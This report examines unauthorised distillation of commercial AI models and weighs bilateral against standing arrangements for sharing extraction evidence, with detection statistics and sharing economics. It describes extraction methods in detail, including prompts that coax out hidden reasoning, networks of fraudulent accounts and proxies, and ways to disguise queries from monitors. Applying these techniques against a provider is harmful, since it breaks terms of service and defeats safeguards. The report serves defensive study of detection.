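# Sharing Evidence of AI Model Extraction: A Standing Mechanism Across Providers, or Bilateral and Ad Hoc Exchange

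## What model extraction is and what sharing evidence of it means

Model extraction is obtaining an AI model's capabilities by querying the model and using its answers, without access to its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The usual method is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is common and often permitted, but it is unauthorised when it breaks the terms of the provider, the company that offers access to the model. A provider may be the model's developer, a cloud platform that hosts it, or an aggregator, which is a service that passes customers' requests to the models of several developers.

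In 2026 American developers and agencies accused several Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale extraction from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and other models. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that these companies spread their requests over several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any single point. The obvious remedy is for providers to share evidence, and some say they do. It is much less clear whether they do so through a permanent, shared arrangement or through exchanges between two companies and disclosures that each company makes when it sees fit.

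Terminology varies. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) uses "distillation attacks" and "model extraction attacks" interchangeably. OpenAI calls unauthorised distillation "adversarial", Anthropic calls it "illicit", and the agencies call it "malicious". Academic usage of "model extraction" is broader. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also includes attempts to infer a model's architecture or parameters.

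### How extraction by distillation works

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that an outsider could copy linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks with a moderate number of queries, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). Later researchers did much the same with image classifiers, and then with language and translation systems.

The logic has not changed much since. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the extractor picks a set of queries Q within a budget B, sends each query x to the target model M and records the answer M(x). The extractor then trains a substitute model M′ to minimize the average of ℓ(M′(x), M(x)) over Q, where ℓ measures how far apart two answers are. With language models, people usually call M the teacher and M′ the student. A commercial rival wants the student to be good at the same work, but has little use for an exact replica.

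An extractor first chooses prompts to suit what it wants to teach the student model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example similar to prompts the company saw repeatedly, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Anyone might send such a prompt once, but an extractor sends tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at one narrow skill. Some prompts ask for answers to train on directly. Others ask the teacher to invent tasks for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or to grade the student's work against a rubric, with the grades serving as the reward. The most valuable material is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model generates on the way to an answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) explains that these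 steps can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Partly for this reason, OpenAI withholds them from users, so extractors write prompts that try to get the model to spell them out.

The extractor then has to collect the answers, at a volume that would stand out on any one account. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so buyers there use proxy services that resell it. Anthropic calls the larger ones "hydra clusters", which are networks of fraudulent accounts that send traffic both to its own API (the interface through which software queries a model) and to cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, another takes its place. The proxies also mix extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe software that automatically switches to another pathway when a provider blocks one.

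The third step is filtering. A student model learns its teacher's mistakes along with its skills, so the extractor has good reason to remove refusals, duplicates and wrong answers. This is easy in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. Filtering can also detect countermeasures. The agencies advise providers who suspect extraction to alter their answers subtly so that the answers are less useful as training data, and they report that the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such changes.

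Distillation happens only at this stage, when the extractor trains a pretrained model to predict the teacher's answers piece by piece. In laboratory distillation, the student can often learn from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next word. *DistillGuard* (2026), a paper that evaluates defences, notes that extraction through an API usually has to rely on the text alone. This makes extraction less efficient, but evidently hasn't deterred extractors.

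This last step happens on the extractor's own machines, where no provider can watch it. A provider sees the prompts and its model's answers, and has to infer the training from them.

### Permitted distillation and stolen weights

The procedure above is not improper in itself. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Some also let outside developers distil their models to build products that do not compete with them, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story of April 2026 published by Hindustan Times. Distillation is improper when the model's developer has not permitted it, and a prompt does not show whether it has. A company that sends a teacher model thousands of similar questions may be evaluating it before a purchase, or labelling its own data within the terms of service. Evidence of extraction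 is therefore nearly always about patterns of use and the identities of users, and its recipient has to trust the sender's judgment to some degree.

Stealing a model's weights is different from extraction. A thief who copies the weights has the model itself and needs no training run, but getting the file normally takes an intrusion or an insider. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who manipulated interactions with the model to make it reproduce its hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or compromising a database.

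Model extraction is not always easy to distinguish from a break-in. In 2024, researchers used only carefully designed queries to recover one part of the weights of production language models, the projection layers. *DistillGuard* treats this as blurring the line between copying what a model does and copying how it is built. One method in the OpenAI case also looks more like hacking than ordinary querying. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, explains that the operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another conversation to decrypt it. Still, the usual case is a customer, often a paying one, who uses the answers in ways the contract forbids. Security teams have long exchanged traces of break-ins, but it is not obvious that a channel built for those would suit evidence about such a customer.

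### Three kinds of evidence, and who holds them

An extraction signal is evidence that extraction may be under way, such as an account pattern, a network address, or a repeated prompt. Such evidence comes in three kinds, which different parties hold.

Traffic and prompts are the most direct evidence of extraction. A single extraction query often looks harmless, so Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare the mix of queries in a whole window of traffic with the provider's past benign traffic. A developer holds the traffic and prompts from its own API. When a model runs on a cloud platform, the platform handles the requests, and how much the developer sees depends on their arrangement. An aggregator handles one customer's requests to several developers' models side by side, though it may not examine them.

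Account and network data include registrations, payment methods, internet addresses, timing, and request metadata. Anthropic relied largely on such data when it attributed campaigns to named companies, and in some cases on corroboration from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Whoever has the customer relationship holds this data. If requests arrive through an aggregator or a proxy, the developer may have only the middleman's details, and the agencies report that some aggregators automatically obscure their users' metadata. Sharing a proxy's address can also harm innocent customers who use it, because a second provider that blocks the address based on the first provider's report will block them too.

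Training on a teacher model's outputs can leave traces in the suspected student model. A provider can watermark the teacher's outputs by hiding a statistical pattern in the text. According to research that *Watermark Basins* (2026) reviews, a student trained on those outputs can carry a residue of the pattern that is specific to the provider's secret key. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) use a method that needs no watermark. They measure how closely a suspect model predicts the teacher's reasoning, and compare the score with those of models they trained with and without that reasoning.

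Anyone can download a suspect model if its developer has published the weights, as most Chinese laboratories do. But checking it for traces of a teacher model also requires the watermark key or a record of the teacher's hidden reasoning, which the teacher's developer holds. A developer can therefore test whether the suspect learned from its own model, but cannot readily test whether it learned from a competitor's. These traces can also be found only after the extraction is finished.

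Government intelligence services and investigators can learn about a company's internal work, which never appears in a provider's logs. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory pairs named Chinese models with the American models whose outputs the agencies say were used to train them. Logs alone could hardly support that claim, because they show only that somebody collected answers. A trace in the student model suggests that it was trained on another model's outputs, but doesn't show who collected them or through which accounts. These gaps are a large part of the reason to combine the evidence.

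### Four arrangements, and standards, which are something else

In ad hoc sharing, an organisation decides case by case whether to disclose evidence, with no duty or routine to do so again. Anthropic uses wording that fits this definition in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), where it writes that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

Bilateral sharing is the exchange of evidence between two organisations under their own contract or understanding. In early 2025, for example, Microsoft and OpenAI, already close business partners, investigated whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs. A developer and the cloud platform that hosts its models are natural candidates for this arrangement.

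In a consortium, three or more organisations share through a common body. Cybersecurity has many such bodies, called information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). CISA's page *Information Sharing and Awareness*, last updated in February 2022, defines an ISAC as a nonprofit, member-driven organisation formed by the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. An information sharing and analysis organisation is looser and can form around a region, a threat or any other shared interest. The candidate for AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Hindustan Times reported that three of the founders were exchanging information on distillation through the Forum. Its story relied on unnamed sources and a confirmation from OpenAI. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

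The fourth arrangement is agency-coordinated, meaning that a government body collects reports from companies, processes them and passes on the results. CISA describes two versions. In one programme, analysts remove proprietary details from members' reports before turning them into products for others. In the other, Automated Indicator Sharing, machines exchange indicators of cyber threats in real time.

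One organisation can use several of these at once. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took its findings from the 2026 campaign to both the Frontier Model Forum and government channels. Public statements are often too vague to show which kind of sharing they describe. *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, a news-agency story carried by Asianet Newsable in November 2026, reports that OpenAI says it shares indicators of compromise with other model providers. That could describe anything from a consortium's weekly feed to a few phone calls.

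A technical standard provides a common language but does not itself transfer data, so it belongs to none of the four. The Traffic Light Protocol, for example, is a set of colour labels that show how widely a recipient may share a document. The agencies' advisory is labelled CLEAR, which allows anyone to pass it on. Catalogues of attacks give each category an identifier, so two companies that use the same one at least know they are discussing the same category. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, matches model extraction to NISTAML.031 in the taxonomy of NIST, the US standards institute, and to AML.T0024.002 in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the nonprofit MITRE.

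They may not know much more than that. In the same guide, the NIST identifier also covers Rowhammer, an attack on memory hardware, so a recipient could not tell from the label alone whether to look at customer accounts or at chips. Even with a perfect vocabulary, somebody would still have to send the evidence.

### What would count as a standing mechanism

A standing mechanism is an arrangement among three or more developers that meets five tests: it has written terms, a named operator, defined data and a routine channel, and that channel outlasts any one incident.

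1. Are there written terms? They should settle who may send evidence, who receives it, and what the recipient may do with it: block an account, for instance, or only investigate.
2. Is there a named operator, a body or office whose job is to receive evidence, check it and pass it on?
3. Does the arrangement define its data? A list of network addresses, a description of a new technique and an accusation against a named company are very different things to receive. "Threat intelligence" could mean any of them.
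4. Is there a routine channel, so that a team with a fresh signal can send it without first having to negotiate whether to talk at all?
5. Does the arrangement continue after the incident that prompted it, and after the people who set it up have changed jobs?

Two further questions are whether the arrangement includes the providers that extractors target and whether it explicitly covers extraction. The NSA, CISA and FBI name variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as sources, and they want cloud platforms and aggregators in the exchange too. An arrangement could pass all five tests and still leave out the company that carries most of the traffic. A general forum for cyber threats might accept an intruder's address but have no category for a subscriber who breaches the terms of service.

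An invented case shows how the tests work. An engineer at one developer notices 600 new accounts that share a handful of payment cards and send variants of the same prompt about tax law, each time asking for every step of the reasoning. Her team bans them. She knows someone on a second developer's security team, so she emails him forty network addresses and the wording of the prompt. He finds 200 such accounts on his company's service and writes back with a detail about how they registered, which leads her to 90 more. They exchange emails for three weeks and stop when the traffic dies down.

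This bilateral, ad hoc exchange was useful, and very likely faster than a committee would have been, but it fails all five tests. The two engineers did not agree on any terms, and neither of them ran a sharing mechanism. The data were whatever she thought to put in the email. The channel was a personal acquaintance, and they stopped using it when the incident ended. The exchange did cover extraction, but it did not reach a third developer, which the same operators had moved to in the second week.

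Suppose the two companies then sign a contract that lists the data fields, names an office to run the exchange and provides for a weekly transfer. If they keep to it, the arrangement now passes the five tests. It is durable bilateral sharing rather than a standing mechanism only because it has two members, and it becomes a standing mechanism if the third developer signs the same terms. Companies have good reasons to keep both the contract and the data confidential, so an outsider might not notice any of this and should then answer several of the tests with "unknown" rather than "no".

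## What theory predicts about pooling evidence

Two developers that share evidence can still miss operators who have moved on to a third developer. A small calculation with invented numbers shows that how much a wider exchange would help depends on how the operators spread their requests.

### A detection example

Suppose four providers each count the requests that match some suspicious pattern. Innocent customers produce an average of 100 matches a day at each provider, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a day's count from the average) of 10. Each provider raises an alarm at 130, three standard deviations above the average, so innocent traffic sets off a given provider's alarm about once every two years.

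An extractor now adds 60 requests a day, 15 at each of the four providers. Each provider's average count rises to 115, which is only 1.5 standard deviations above its usual level, and no analyst would investigate so small a rise. If the counts follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, each provider has about a 7% chance of reaching 130 on a given day, and there is about a 24% chance that at least one of them does.

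If the providers add their counts together, the normal total is 400, with a standard deviation of 20 rather than 40, because random swings at different providers partly cancel. The extra 60 requests now put the total three standard deviations above normal, so an alarm set at 460 has a 50% chance of detecting the campaign. It also produces a quarter as many false alarms as the four separate alarms did. If the providers lower the pooled threshold to about 451, they get as many false alarms as they did with the separate alarms and detect the campaign about 67% of the time.

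The result reverses if the extractor sends all 60 requests to one provider. That provider sees 160 matches, six standard deviations above normal, and almost certainly raises an alarm. The pooled count is still three standard deviations above normal, because the other providers add random variation but no evidence.

| Providers the campaign uses | Excess at each one used (standard deviations) | Chance that any one raises an alarm | Pooled excess (standard deviations) | Chance of a pooled alarm at 460 |
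|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 24% | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 41% | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 3 | 50% |
| 1 | 6 | over 99% | 3 | 50% |

Pooling therefore helps against campaigns spread across many providers, which is how the NSA, CISA and FBI describe the Chinese companies' operations. It does little for a provider that is the only target, although that provider can still warn the others before the operators move on to them. Providers can also keep their own alarms and add a pooled one, though this adds some false alarms.

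Much of the spreading happens across accounts at a single provider, which can add up their activity without anyone's permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 per account on average. A provider can also wait for more data. If the campaign in the example continues for four days, adding up one provider's four daily counts shows the same excess of three standard deviations that pooling showed in one day. Pooling saves three days, which matters a lot if the operators keep changing accounts. Qian (2026) writes in a ChinaTalk article that suppliers of the proxies that resell Claude in China can set up a new proxy within hours of a ban.

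The example assumes that innocent traffic rises and falls independently at each provider, but a popular new benchmark might push up the counts everywhere in the same week. In the extreme case, where all four counts move together, the pooled standard deviation is 40, the excess falls back to 1.5 standard deviations, and the providers gain nothing by pooling.

It also assumes that all four providers count the same thing. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs in the agencies' advisory, including round-the-clock use without idle periods, odd ratios of subscription use to API use, and new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once. Each provider can look for these signs in its own records, and providers can add their counts together if they agree on definitions. But none of these signs shows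 that accounts on two services belong to the same operator. To show that, both providers need a field they can match, such as a payment card, a network address or the wording of a prompt. Operators strip identifying information from their requests to prevent such matching.

A good field makes extraction much easier to detect. Suppose that counting only requests with a particular prompt template cuts the innocent matches at each provider from 100 to 25, with a standard deviation of 5. The 15 extra requests then stand out by three standard deviations at every provider before any pooling, and by six in the pooled count. Telling other providers which template to look for may help them as much as a shared database would. Real traffic is messier than this example, and detection rates have to be measured in experiments.

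### Why each firm would rather receive

Even if pooling evidence works, a firm may prefer to leave it to others. In an invented example with three firms, contributing evidence costs a firm 3 units, which covers analysts' time, removing customers' details, and legal review, including any antitrust risk. Each firm gains 2 units from every other firm that contributes.

| Other firms that contribute | Payoff if this firm contributes | Payoff if it only receives |
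|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

If all three contribute, each ends up with 1. But whatever the others do, each firm is better off by 3 if it keeps its evidence to itself, so all three withhold their evidence and get nothing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies the same idea to AI safety, where developers may cut corners because each believes it does better by defecting, even though all would gain from cooperation.

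If only contributors receive evidence, a firm that withholds its own gets 0 in every case. When the other two contribute, the third therefore prefers to join them and earn 1. Full sharing can then sustain itself, but so can no sharing, because a firm that starts alone loses 3 and gains nothing. Two firms that start together each lose 3 and gain only 2, so in this example a pair cannot form first and then recruit a third member. All three have to commit at once, and somebody has to bring them together.

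This result comes from the fixed cost. If the cost were 1 instead of 3, each member of a pair would gain 1. An engineer who emails an acquaintance at another company spends very little, so informal bilateral sharing may be worthwhile even where a formal version, with lawyers and a data pipeline, would need more members to cover its costs.

The rule also has to be enforceable. A firm can qualify by sending stale or useless evidence, and a firm that sends nothing may have seen nothing. Repeated dealings help somewhat. If two firms stop sharing for good once the third withholds, the third gains 4 once and nothing afterwards, compared with 1 in every round if it keeps contributing. Withholding is then the better choice only if the firm values the next round at less than three quarters of the current one. The threat works only if the other firms notice the withholding, which is hard when they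 have never seen the evidence.

### Why small clubs form

More partners also mean more ways for evidence to leak. Suppose a firm with m partners receives a payoff of 2m − 1 − 0.5m². Each partner still brings a gain of 2, but the fixed cost is now 1. The last term, the expected damage from leaks, grows with the square of m because each new partner adds both a place where a leak could start and more material that could leak.

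Each member's payoff is 0.5 with one partner, 1 with two, 0.5 with three and −1 with four. The best club therefore has three members, the minimum for a standing mechanism. A fourth firm would gain 0.5 by joining, but each existing member would lose 0.5, so the members have good reason to refuse it. No club would be worthwhile at the earlier fixed cost of 3.

A small group is worse at detection, though. If only three of the four providers in the first example pool their counts, they see 45 extra requests against a standard deviation of about 17. The excess falls to 2.6 standard deviations, and the chance of a pooled alarm falls to about 34%. Detection becomes even less likely if the operators learn which providers are outside the group and shift their requests to them. An outside provider that examines its traffic would notice a large shift, but an aggregator that doesn't might not.

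If leaks did less damage, the club could be bigger. With a last term of 0.25m² instead of 0.5m², the best number of partners would be four and the payoff would be 3. This is a strong argument for having an operator remove sensitive details before passing evidence on. INSA's *Challenges and Opportunities of Enabling Information Sharing* (2024), a paper from a trade association for intelligence and national security, recommends that firms use ISACs to make their sources anonymous.

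Felstead argues that direct ties allow binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of technical expertise, while a body such as the Frontier Model Forum can coordinate high-level principles and some information sharing. The two can coexist, since two companies might discuss a detection method in detail and send everyone else only the network addresses it identifies.

### Two economic models of security sharing

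Economists took up these problems after the American government began to promote ISACs. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each choose how much to spend on protecting their data. Firm i loses Lᵢ if an attacker gets in. It chooses its spending xᵢ to minimise

P(xᵢ, θⱼxⱼ)Lᵢ + xᵢ

where P is the probability of a breach. The other firm spends xⱼ and passes on a share θⱼ of its security information, between none (0) and all (1). Its spending therefore helps firm i only to the extent that it shares. The model assumes that both firms are risk-neutral and that a breach at one neither helps nor harms the other.

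Gordon and colleagues first suppose that somebody can enforce sharing at no cost. Each firm then spends no more on security than it did alone, and its total expected cost falls. In the simplest version, the information one firm shares directly substitutes for the other's spending. If each firm would spend 100 alone and passes on half of what it knows, each now spends about 67, receives the equivalent of 33, and is as secure as before.

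Under other assumptions, sharing may raise or lower security. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is better off because it saves more than it expects to lose, but a government that wants better protection may be less satisfied with the result.

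When the firms instead decide for themselves how much to share, the only equilibrium is for both to share nothing. Each holds back because a better-informed partner spends less on its own security and then has less to send back. This reason differs from the one in the three-firm example, since sending information is free in this model. *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, from the Congressional Research Service, likewise treats cybersecurity as a problem of misaligned incentives.

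Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing body charge each firm for its partner's actual losses and pay the firm a fixed subsidy equal to the losses the partner would expect if both behaved ideally. Each firm would then care about its partner's losses as much as its own. But the body would have to verify those losses, and the paper's analysis also assumes it knows how vulnerable each firm is. This looks unworkable for model extraction, because it is very hard to estimate what a developer loses when a competitor trains on its outputs. INSA also lists financial losses from incidents among the things that firms generally don't share, even after an ordinary breach.

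Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, add competition, which Gordon and colleagues leave out. In their model, two firms sell rival products. Each firm decides how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then sets its price. A firm that shares risks a leak that would scare off customers, and this cost rises faster the more it shares. Sharing also makes the competitor's security cheaper and reassures the competitor's customers.

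Firms in this model share something but never everything. This follows partly from Gal-Or and Ghose's assumption that the first bit of sharing brings a net gain and the last bit a net loss. The other results are more informative. Sharing and investment reinforce each other, whereas Gordon and colleagues found that sharing reduces spending. Large firms share more than small ones, and firms that join one after another share more than firms that decide at the same time.

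Firms share more when their products are closer substitutes. Sharing raises demand for the competitor's product, so the competitor raises its price, and the firm that shared can then charge more too. Firms gain more from this effect when price competition is stronger. The higher prices might concern an antitrust authority.

The leading AI developers seem to fit this model well, since they are large and sell similar products, but it is doubtful that sharing would raise demand for those products. A bank's customers care whether the bank is secure, whereas someone who pays for a chatbot has little reason to care whether a laboratory in another country trains on its answers, and may well object if the provider passes account details to a competitor. Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms share nothing if sharing reduces demand.

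A student model trained on Claude's answers also competes with GPT and Gemini, so OpenAI and Google have some reason to want Anthropic's defences to work. Neither theoretical model accounts for this reason to share. But Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a firm has less reason to share if its profits rise when a competitor suffers a breach, a possibility they set aside to keep their model simple. Developers that lose customers to a cheap Chinese model probably have more to gain from each other's security than rivals in most industries do, but this is a judgement about the market that can't be derived from the models.

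### Leaked methods and exposed customers

A central body may reduce what each member sees, but it also puts everyone's evidence in one place, where it could leak. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in January 2003 the security company NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems, of passing its vulnerability reports to third parties that included potential competitors. NGSS cut ties with CERT. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

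For extraction, the most damaging leak might be a detection method. INSA warns that adversaries who learn how a defender finds them will change their behaviour. An operator who discovers that providers count a certain prompt template can reword it within hours. A provider can guard against this by sharing the network addresses it has found without explaining how it found them. The recipients must then trust the addresses or test them against their own traffic. If four providers block the same addresses within an hour, the operators will still realise that the providers share evidence, and may guess which detail linked the accounts.

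Keeping indicators secret also leaves some defenders uninformed. The NSA, CISA and FBI published theirs in a document that anyone, including Chinese companies, may pass on. They evidently thought it more important to inform defenders than to hide the indicators from operators. Publishing makes sense for a general sign such as round-the-clock use, which is hard for operators to give up, but less sense for a prompt template, which they can easily change.

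Sharing evidence can also expose customers' private information. Firms that exchange ordinary cyber threat information generally leave out personal data and anything that could identify the sharing firm, and INSA sees no need to include it. Leaving it out works when the evidence is malware, but in an extraction case the evidence is often a customer's account, and the prompts may contain somebody's source code or medical history. Providers can compare coded fingerprints of payment card numbers without revealing the numbers, but ordinary fingerprints find only exact matches, so they would miss a reworded prompt.

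Sharing evidence may also embarrass the sender. A developer that reports thousands of fraudulent accounts shows how many got past its registration checks, and perhaps how long they went unnoticed. A competitor could use that to win customers. These risks are a reason to limit the fields that providers exchange and to state in advance how recipients may use them. They are a weaker reason to exchange nothing, since a network address or a prompt template reveals much less than a customer file.

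### Logs bought from legitimate users

Pooling evidence is even more limited when the extractor sends no requests. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that foreign actors buy logs of other people's conversations with American models, held on legitimate accounts. The buyer can train on the prompts and answers, but the provider sees only ordinary customer activity.

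In the detection example, the 60 requests that the extractor wants would already be among the 100 innocent matches at each provider. The excess is zero at every provider and remains zero when the providers add their counts together. The customers have no common operator, payment card or prompt template to match, because they are connected only by a later sale elsewhere.

Qian describes how such a trade could work at scale. The Chinese proxies, known as "transfer stations", often charge about a tenth of the official price for Claude, and their customers include students, professors, hobbyists and software developers. Each request passes through the proxy's server, which can keep the full prompt, the answer and any tool use. Logs from coding work are especially useful for training because they contain real engineering decisions and answers that a person has checked. According to Qian, several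 Chinese developers said, in effect, that cheap access attracts customers and the profit comes from the logs.

There is still little evidence of this trade. Qian writes that it "remains unverified" whether proxy operators systematically harvest and sell logs, and to whom. Several datasets of unclear origin containing reasoning outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They prove that somebody collected the outputs, but not that a proxy sold them.

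Transfer stations also leave providers more evidence than an individual customer selling logs does, because they send many people's requests from the same servers. Providers that share those servers' addresses could find and block a station sooner, but they still couldn't tell from the traffic whether its operator sells the logs. A software company that sells logs from its own properly registered account wouldn't leave even this evidence.

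Purchased logs are an imperfect substitute for direct extraction. The buyer cannot choose the questions, so the logs may contain little about the narrow skill it wants to teach. They include the model's hidden reasoning only if someone managed to capture it. They also may not come from the advertised model. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxies by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with almost 84% through the official API. A laboratory that needs reliable answers to particular questions therefore still has reason to query the real model itself, and pooled evidence can help catch those requests.

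## What experiments show about detecting extraction

A provider gains from another's evidence only if it would otherwise have missed the extraction campaign or caught it later. Researchers have measured how much one provider can detect in its own traffic, and how much more it finds when it examines accounts together or starts from accounts it already suspects. Providers have to rely mainly on detection, because altering a model's answers does little to stop extraction. *DistillGuard* compared nine configurations of these defences on three benchmarks, and most gave limited protection even against the simplest attacker.

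Much of the research concerns other kinds of model. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of which dealt with image classifiers. Even among those 47, the set-ups differed so much that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared.

### Monitors that watch one account at a time

*PRADA* (2018) describes how to copy an image classifier and how to detect the copying. Its experiments used 70,000 handwritten digits and about 50,000 photographs of traffic signs. The best copy of the digit classifier agreed with the original about 98% of the time after 102,400 queries, nearly all of them computer-made variations on a few real images. The detector measures how far each new query is from that customer's nearest earlier query. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve, and a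 stream of artificial variations breaks this pattern.

This method works only while extractors send artificial variations. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that it detects these well but is insensitive to attacks that use real images from an unrelated collection. It fails almost completely on text. When Liu and colleagues applied the original procedure to language queries, it flagged 51.6% of innocent users and 49.0% of extractors, which is no better than chance. SEAT, a later method that looks for pairs of very similar queries, flagged 14.3% of innocent users and 15.0% of extractors.

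Dividing the queries among accounts makes extraction harder to detect, because the monitor has fewer queries to judge from each account. In image experiments reported in *FDINet* (2023), both older methods failed to detect extraction from batches of 50 queries. Monitoring users together works better. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) describes a monitor that estimates how much of a model its users have collectively learned. After 1,000 queries from each user, the estimate was 28% for one user, 51% for three and 69% for five. A provider with its alarm set at 50% would probably have missed all five users if it had monitored them separately.

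### Detecting extraction in language-model traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector tests a whole window of traffic. It converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance between the embeddings in the window and those of past innocent traffic. They tested it on 14 pairings of extraction queries with ordinary ones, in windows of 1,500 queries. The detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of innocent windows. It caught every window in which extraction made up at least a quarter of the traffic, 93.7% of those with a 10% share, and 59.0% of those with a 5% share.

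On five of the pairings, with extraction at 5% of traffic, detection rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500. This suggests that providers could gain by combining their traffic, but only if the extractor is using most of them. The squared distance the detector measures grows with the square of the extractor's share ρ, while its random variation shrinks in proportion to the number of queries n. Signal strength therefore depends on nρ².

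Suppose four similar providers each have a window of n = 1,500 queries and an extraction share of ρ = 10%. Then nρ² is 15 for each provider and 60 for the combined window. If only one provider has any extraction, combining the windows cuts the share to 2.5% and nρ² to 3.75, a quarter of that provider's value alone.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, comes closest to testing pooling directly. Khilar used WildChat, a public log of conversations with a chatbot, and treated each internet address in it as an account. He added a campaign of 50 accounts to each week's traffic. Together they sent about 1,640 queries, or about 33 per account, no more than a typical user sent. In the basic version, most of these queries were problems from a mathematics dataset. His monitors search for groups of accounts whose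 topics are unusual in the same way.

He finalized the design, then ran it once on 17 weeks of traffic he had not used before. The group monitors caught the basic campaign in 86–100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without one. On the earlier weeks, monitors that judged accounts one by one had caught it at most 1% of the time. Within one provider, examining accounts together can therefore reveal a campaign that examining them one by one would miss.

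However, the campaign accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts in each test. Among 100,000 customers, 50 accounts would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught much while keeping false alarms low. Adding other providers' customers would not raise the share, but a shared signal might. If a list of suspicious network addresses narrowed those 100,000 customers to 200, including the 50, the share would be 25%, within the range where the monitors worked. Nobody has tested this combination, and customers who share a suspicious address may be less varied than a random group.

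More data also can't separate an extractor from innocent customers who behave identically. By Khilar's bound, if an innocent group that looks exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, a monitor limited to false alarms in a fraction α of weeks can detect the campaign in at most a fraction α/π of weeks. Suppose the group is a company that runs a benchmark from several accounts in one week out of five, and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks. The monitor can then detect the campaign in at most 5% of weeks. When Khilar simulated innocent groups running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, one of his monitors flagged them in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged extraction.

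Extractors can also disguise their queries. In both sets of experiments, disguising them reduced detection, sometimes to zero, but made the copied model worse. Khilar trained a small student model on what each campaign collected. Campaigns that escaped every detector gave the student at most 42% of the improvement that an undisguised campaign did. He used one very small model and one mathematics benchmark, so the figure could be quite different for a commercial laboratory. A proxy that forwards real customers' requests needs no disguise. Khilar did not simulate such proxies, but he thinks that monitoring queries alone may never detect them.

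The undisguised campaign typically triggered an alarm in its first week, but by then the student model had already gained about 9 percentage points on the benchmark, compared with about 16 after 10,000 queries. A warning from another provider before the first query would help more than a better detector at the end of the week.

### Starting from accounts already known

A provider that receives such a warning can use it to find other accounts. When one of Khilar's group monitors raised an alarm, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. When he gave the method 30% of the campaign's accounts at the start, it recovered 96–100% of the total. The conditions were favourable, since he assumed the provider knew how many accounts the campaign had, and he chose the alarm threshold using the test data.

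Timing can show that accounts are connected without anyone reading the prompts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies the software that decides which account sends each request. Suppose eight copies of a program rotate through 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending another request. About eight accounts are then busy at any moment. If 40 unrelated accounts were each busy a fifth of the time, the average would also be eight, but the number would typically vary by about 2.5 in either direction. The unusually steady number shows that the 40 accounts are run by the same software.

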